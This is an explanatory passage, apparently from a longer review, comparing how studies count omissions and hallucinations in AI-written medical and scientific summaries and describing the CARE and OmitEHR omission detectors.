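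The two errors also need separate thresholds. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) marks unsupported sentences in a medical summary and, separately, source sentences that seem both important and missing from the summary. One threshold limits the chance that a document contains any unmarked unsupported sentence. Two more, for importance and coverage, limit the average share of omissions left unmarked. With both limits set at 15%, the system met them on average in all five tasks, judged against labels from GPT-5. To do so, it had to mark 8% to 24% of the summary sentences but 26% to 72% of the source sentences. On long documents, a person looking for omissions would still have to read well over half of the source.

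## Omissions and additions counted in medical and scientific summaries

When physicians count the errors in AI-written medical summaries, they usually find more omissions than unsupported additions. Published omission rates range from about 3% to 47%, but the studies counted different things.

### Sentences, summaries and comments

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted hallucinations and omissions by sentence. Their 18 experiments, which mostly varied the prompts and steps GPT-4 used to write notes, produced 450 notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors from a group of 50 compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A note sentence counted as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a transcript sentence counted as an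 omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. The doctors found 191 hallucinations in 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and 1,712 omissions in 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted summaries with at least one error. GPT-4 summarised the physician's note for each of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco, and two emergency medicine residents reviewed every summary. Of the summaries, 47% omitted something relevant, 42% contained information absent from the note, 10% contradicted the note and 33% had no errors.

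In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians in San Diego tried a summary tool built into their hospital's record system and could comment on its output. Two reviewers sorted the comments on 147 summaries and found 46 mentions of missing information and five of hallucinated or wrong information. Nobody checked the summaries sentence by sentence, so these figures include only what the physicians noticed and decided to report.

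A separate category contained 27 comments about technical limits, mainly how much text the tool could read. In one case it could summarise only two notes. Whether the contents of the unread notes count as omissions depends on whether the source is defined as the patient's whole chart or only the notes the tool processed.

| Study | Unit | Omissions | Unsupported additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |
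| Williams and colleagues | Summary with at least one error | 47% | 42% absent from the note, 10% contradicted |
| Kahl and colleagues | Comment | 46 comments | 5 comments |

All three studies used versions of GPT-4 from 2023, so the rates say little about how often current models make these errors.

### Why a rate per sentence looks so low

A long summary has more chances to contain an error than a short one. If each sentence has the same chance r of being wrong, and errors are independent, then for a summary of n sentences:

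share of summaries with at least one error = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The notes that Asgari and colleagues examined averaged 29 sentences. At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 35% of them would contain at least one hallucination, not far from the 42% that Williams and colleagues found. At the same rate, the share would be 14% for notes of ten sentences and 77% for notes of a hundred. The transcripts averaged 110 sentences, so the same calculation applied to omissions implies that 98% of the notes would have at least one.

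The true shares are probably lower because the errors were not independent. One of the 18 experiments produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations.

Errors per document are a somewhat fairer comparison. Williams and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments into 64 omissions, 48 hallucinations and 10 inaccuracies, which gives these averages:

| | Asgari and colleagues | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
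| Omissions per document | 3.8 | 0.64 |
| Unsupported additions per document | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The study with an omission rate of 3.45% therefore found about six times as many omissions per document as the study with a rate of 47%. This doesn't prove that its notes were worse. If a patient mentions the same symptom in three sentences and the note omits it, counting by transcript sentence may give three omissions, while a reviewer of the whole summary would probably record one.

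Reviews still report such figures as a single range. When introducing CARE, Bedi and colleagues cite omission rates from 3–4% to 47%, taken from these two studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for hallucinations, and the lower figure matches the per-sentence rate in Asgari's study.

Reporting both kinds of rate avoids the problem. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* reports average claim precision along with the share of notes whose precision is below 1.00 and below 0.95. Whether a note meets the 0.95 threshold still depends on its length, since a note with one unsupported claim meets it only if it has at least 20 claims.

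Subtracting the 3.45% omission rate from 100% also doesn't give recall, because the doctors marked only clinically relevant sentences as omissions, but the denominator includes every sentence in the transcript. If half the sentences were irrelevant, the omission rate among the relevant ones would be 6.9%.

The pooled rate also does not describe any particular system, because clinicians wrote the notes in one experiment and another started from deliberately flawed notes. Results also varied greatly with the prompt. With the best prompt for omissions, GPT-4 left out 54 of the 2,755 transcript sentences (2.0%). Splitting text into claims is useful for checking a summary, but when GPT-4 had to extract a list of short facts before writing the note, it left out 235 sentences (8.5%) and hallucinated more.

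The definition of an unsupported addition can change the reported rate as much as the unit of counting does. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, a study of AI-written rehabilitation reports, sorted 1,190 phrases into three groups, including hallucinations (9.0%) and deductions (19.7%). Counting deductions as unsupported would raise the rate for the same text from 9.0% to 28.7%.

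### Which error does more harm

Asgari and colleagues called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They classed 44% of hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of omissions, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to harm patients. This is true of a single error, but the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations, because omissions were much more common overall.

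Williams and colleagues found the opposite for single errors. A senior emergency physician scored the potential harm of each error from 0 (none) to 7 (death).

| Error in GPT-4's summaries | Number | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 0.67 |
| Hallucination | 48 | 0.42 |
| Inaccuracy | 10 | 0.70 |

The low score for hallucinations partly reflects how the study worked. To protect patients' privacy, the hospital had removed identifying words from the notes, and in 15 cases GPT-4 filled the gaps with invented text. Many other hallucinations were follow-up instructions or advice on when to return to hospital, which were often appropriate but weren't in the physician's note. Excluding both kinds of hallucination would raise the share of error-free summaries from 33% to 47%.

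One of the filled gaps was also the most dangerous error in the study, scoring 6. The summary gave the diagnosis as vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. Two omissions scored 4. One summary didn't mention that staff had activated the hospital's stroke emergency procedure, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

The two studies had different results for the average error, but omissions made up most of the total in both. They were 77% of the major errors in Asgari's study and about 61% of all harm points in Williams's study. The second figure is only a rough guide because it adds scores from a scale whose steps are not equal amounts of harm.

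Omissions don't always outnumber hallucinations. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, used Asgari's definition of a major error and found 19 hallucinations, ten of them major, but only one omission, which was major.

### Scoring importance by diagnosis or by rubric

In Williams's study, physician reviewers agreed less often about omissions, the facts a summary should have included, than about errors in what it said. Before they discussed their differences, they agreed on 91.9% of judgements about omissions, 93.6% about hallucinations and 95.8% about inaccuracies. General-purpose metrics use a language model to rate each fact's importance, while some medical detectors base the rating on the fact's relevance to clinical decisions.

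MED-OMIT, a 2025 metric, estimates the importance of each fact that a generated note leaves out. As *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the metric extracts short facts from a conversation between doctor and patient, and an LLM judge identifies those missing from the note. The metric then weights each missing fact by how much it affects a simulated list of possible diagnoses.

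Suppose a patient with chest pain says that the pain spreads to the left arm and that the family has just moved house. Omitting the arm pain could lower a heart attack on the list of likely diagnoses, so this fact would get a high weight. Omitting the move would probably not change the list.

This definition of "important" is concrete but narrow. A penicillin allergy may be irrelevant to diagnosing chest pain but vital when someone prescribes an antibiotic. Several omissions in Williams's study were of this kind, including allergies and specialist consultations.

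CARE, the system that Bedi and colleagues developed to mark possible errors for review, uses a more general rating. An LLM judge rates every source sentence five times on two scales. For importance, "essential" counts as 1, "relevant" as 0.5 and "not relevant" as 0. For coverage, the values are 1 for covered, 0.5 for partly covered and 0 for omitted. CARE averages the five ratings and marks a sentence as a likely omission if:

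importance ≥ τ and 1 − coverage ≥ γ

Suppose the judge rates the sentence about the crack in the bridge's pier "essential" four times and "relevant" once, for an importance of 0.9, and "omitted" all five times, for a coverage of 0. With τ at 0.6 and γ at 0.5, CARE marks the sentence. It does not mark a sentence about the handrail with an importance of 0.1, even if the summary omits it. CARE can also mark a partly covered sentence, depending on γ.

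CARE sets the thresholds using labeled documents. It starts with a pair low enough to mark everything, then tests a fixed sequence of increasingly strict pairs. It stops when the data no longer show, with 95% confidence, that the average share of missed omissions is within the chosen limit. It then uses the passing pair that marks the fewest sentences.

The two thresholds have to be set together, because each one can exclude some real omissions. When Bedi and colleagues set the importance threshold first and then added a coverage threshold without further testing, the average share of missed omissions rose above the 15% limit, to between 19% and 50% depending on the dataset.

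The guarantee depends on the quality of the labels, which seem too demanding for long records. GPT-5 labelled a source sentence as important if a good summary should retain it, using the human-written summary as a guide. In a set of private discharge records, it labelled 61% of the source sentences as omissions, or about 219 per record, while the summaries averaged about 36 sentences. One summary sentence can cover several source sentences, and hospital notes are repetitive, but a summary of that length could hardly convey so much.

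This also helps explain why CARE marks about two thirds of the text in these records. By GPT-5's labels, roughly 84% of the marked sentences are real omissions, so false alarms are not the main cause. A better judge could reduce the marked text only slightly unless the definition of an important sentence also became stricter.

CARE helped in a small trial in which three clinicians completed 75 reviews, looking for important information missing from a summary. Without CARE, they found 50.4% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled. With it, 79.0% were either found by the clinicians or marked by CARE, and reviews still took about 11 minutes. The share the clinicians found themselves rose to 60.3%, but this could be chance (p = 0.08). The clinicians were looking for omissions and had the source in front of them, so a busy physician who reads only the summary would presumably notice fewer than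 they did without CARE.

### Learning importance from past summaries

OmitEHR, Lin and colleagues' detector, learns from what clinicians chose to include in the past. Its training data are 5,000 hospital admissions, each with its notes and the clinician's written account of the patient's stay. Most of these accounts predate the widespread use of LLMs.

The researchers split the notes into 2.9 million sentences. They chose sentences over short claims because a simple program can split them consistently, whereas an LLM would have to process every note and might lose or change clinical details. GPT-5-mini then compared each sentence with the clinician's summary and gave it one of three labels:

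| Label | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Supports nothing in the summary | 63.5% |
| 1 | Supports a statement in the summary but adds a value, time or method that the summary lacks | 30.5% |
| 2 | States the same fact as the summary | 5.9% |

Two clinicians independently labelled 300 of these sentences. Their agreement with each other was 0.65, measured by a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. GPT-5-mini's agreement with them was 0.45 and 0.41. When both clinicians disagreed with GPT-5-mini, a third annotator agreed with the model in 26 of 58 cases, so some of the disagreement comes from sentences that are hard to classify.

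A small language model learned from these labels to predict whether a clinician would include a sentence, with labels 1 and 2 both counting as included. For a new patient, OmitEHR works in three steps:

1. The small model scores every sentence in the notes and keeps the 100 highest-scoring ones.
2. An LLM uses the same three labels to compare each of these with the AI-written summary.
3. OmitEHR reports the sentences with label 0 as possible omissions.

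OmitEHR counts only label 0 as an omission, so a partly conveyed sentence gets full credit. If a note gives a drug and its dose but the summary mentions only the drug, OmitEHR may count the sentence as covered. In a test with 25 admissions, a quarter of the top 100 sentences had label 1 (partly conveyed), so many missing details could go unreported.

The LLM checks at most 100 sentences however long the record is, which keeps the cost low. Checking one summary took 17.7 to 19.5 seconds and cost $0.03 with GPT-5-mini or $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the same LLM also rated the importance of every sentence, the cost would be 5.6 to 6.7 times as high. The training labels were a one-time expense of about $678.

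The evidence that OmitEHR judges importance better than an LLM is mixed. On GPT-5-mini's labels, OmitEHR ranked sentences slightly better than GPT-5-mini itself did without seeing the clinician's summary (AUROC 0.83 versus 0.81), but OmitEHR had been trained on labels of the same kind. On the clinicians' labels for the 300 sentences, the LLM did better (0.86 versus 0.82), though the difference could be due to chance. When only directly stated facts counted as important, OmitEHR did better on the clinicians' labels (0.85 versus 0.69), but the sample was again too small to rule out chance.

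A more practical test used summaries that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for 25 admissions. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions from OmitEHR and from a full LLM pipeline, without knowing which system produced them. GPT-5-mini rated importance in the full LLM pipeline, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked coverage for both systems.

| Result | OmitEHR | Full LLM pipeline |
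|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Top-ranked candidates confirmed by at least one | 48% | 52% |

OmitEHR found more confirmed omissions overall, but its top suggestion was no better than the LLM's. The clinicians often disagreed about its candidates (kappa 0.43), so the figure of 5.64 depends on counting an omission when either clinician confirmed it. When they rejected a candidate, they usually considered the information too unimportant to include. The comparison used a small 2025 model to rate importance, and a stronger one might narrow the gap.

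These counts measure how many of OmitEHR's suggestions were right, not how many omissions it missed. To find the missed ones, someone would have to read about 580 sentences per admission. On average, only 52% of the sentences with labels 1 or 2 were in the top 100, so the LLM never checked the rest. The review also included no deliberately unimportant sentences to test how readily the clinicians confirmed a suggestion. Each candidate came with an LLM-written explanation of its context, which may have influenced the clinicians.

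All the training data came from internal medicine at one hospital. If clinicians there routinely left out something important, OmitEHR would learn to ignore it too. Even so, both clinicians in the review confirmed at least one omission in nearly every summary, which is good evidence that omissions persisted in summaries from a newer model than GPT-4.

### Additions that the experts left out

A human-written reference is no more complete for checking additions than for checking omissions. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (August 2026) compared LLM and expert answers to questions about 24 research papers on a possible link between a virus and breast cancer. The questions covered topics such as a study's limitations and the methods that most affected its findings.

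For 75 answers, the researchers combined the responses of three experts into one reference and compared each model's answer with it. They checked the paper if an answer contained information that the experts hadn't given. The table counts answers, not individual claims.

| Model | Answers that omitted expert information | Answers with extra information | Extra information supported by the paper | Extra information wrong |
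|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 51 | 51 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 64 | 62 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 69 | 62 | 7 |

Across the four models, the paper supported the extra information in 237 of 246 cases (96%). A metric that treated the experts' answers as complete would have counted all 246 as unsupported. The models often gave more detail about methods and sometimes raised important points that all three experts had missed. Das and colleagues found a similar pattern in legal answers, where the legal text supported most claims missing from the reference answer.

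The nine errors show why the additions still need checking. In one case GPT-5 Nano misread a table, and in another it wrongly stated that a study lacked appropriate controls and called this a critical flaw. Checking only against the experts' answers would not distinguish the second error from a correct detail the experts had left out.

The high omission counts need the same caution, because most of the missing information was minor and some of what the experts had written didn't answer the question. The reference also combined answers from three experts, who often focused on different points. The more serious omissions concerned methods, where the models often failed to discuss sample size or possible errors in the paper.
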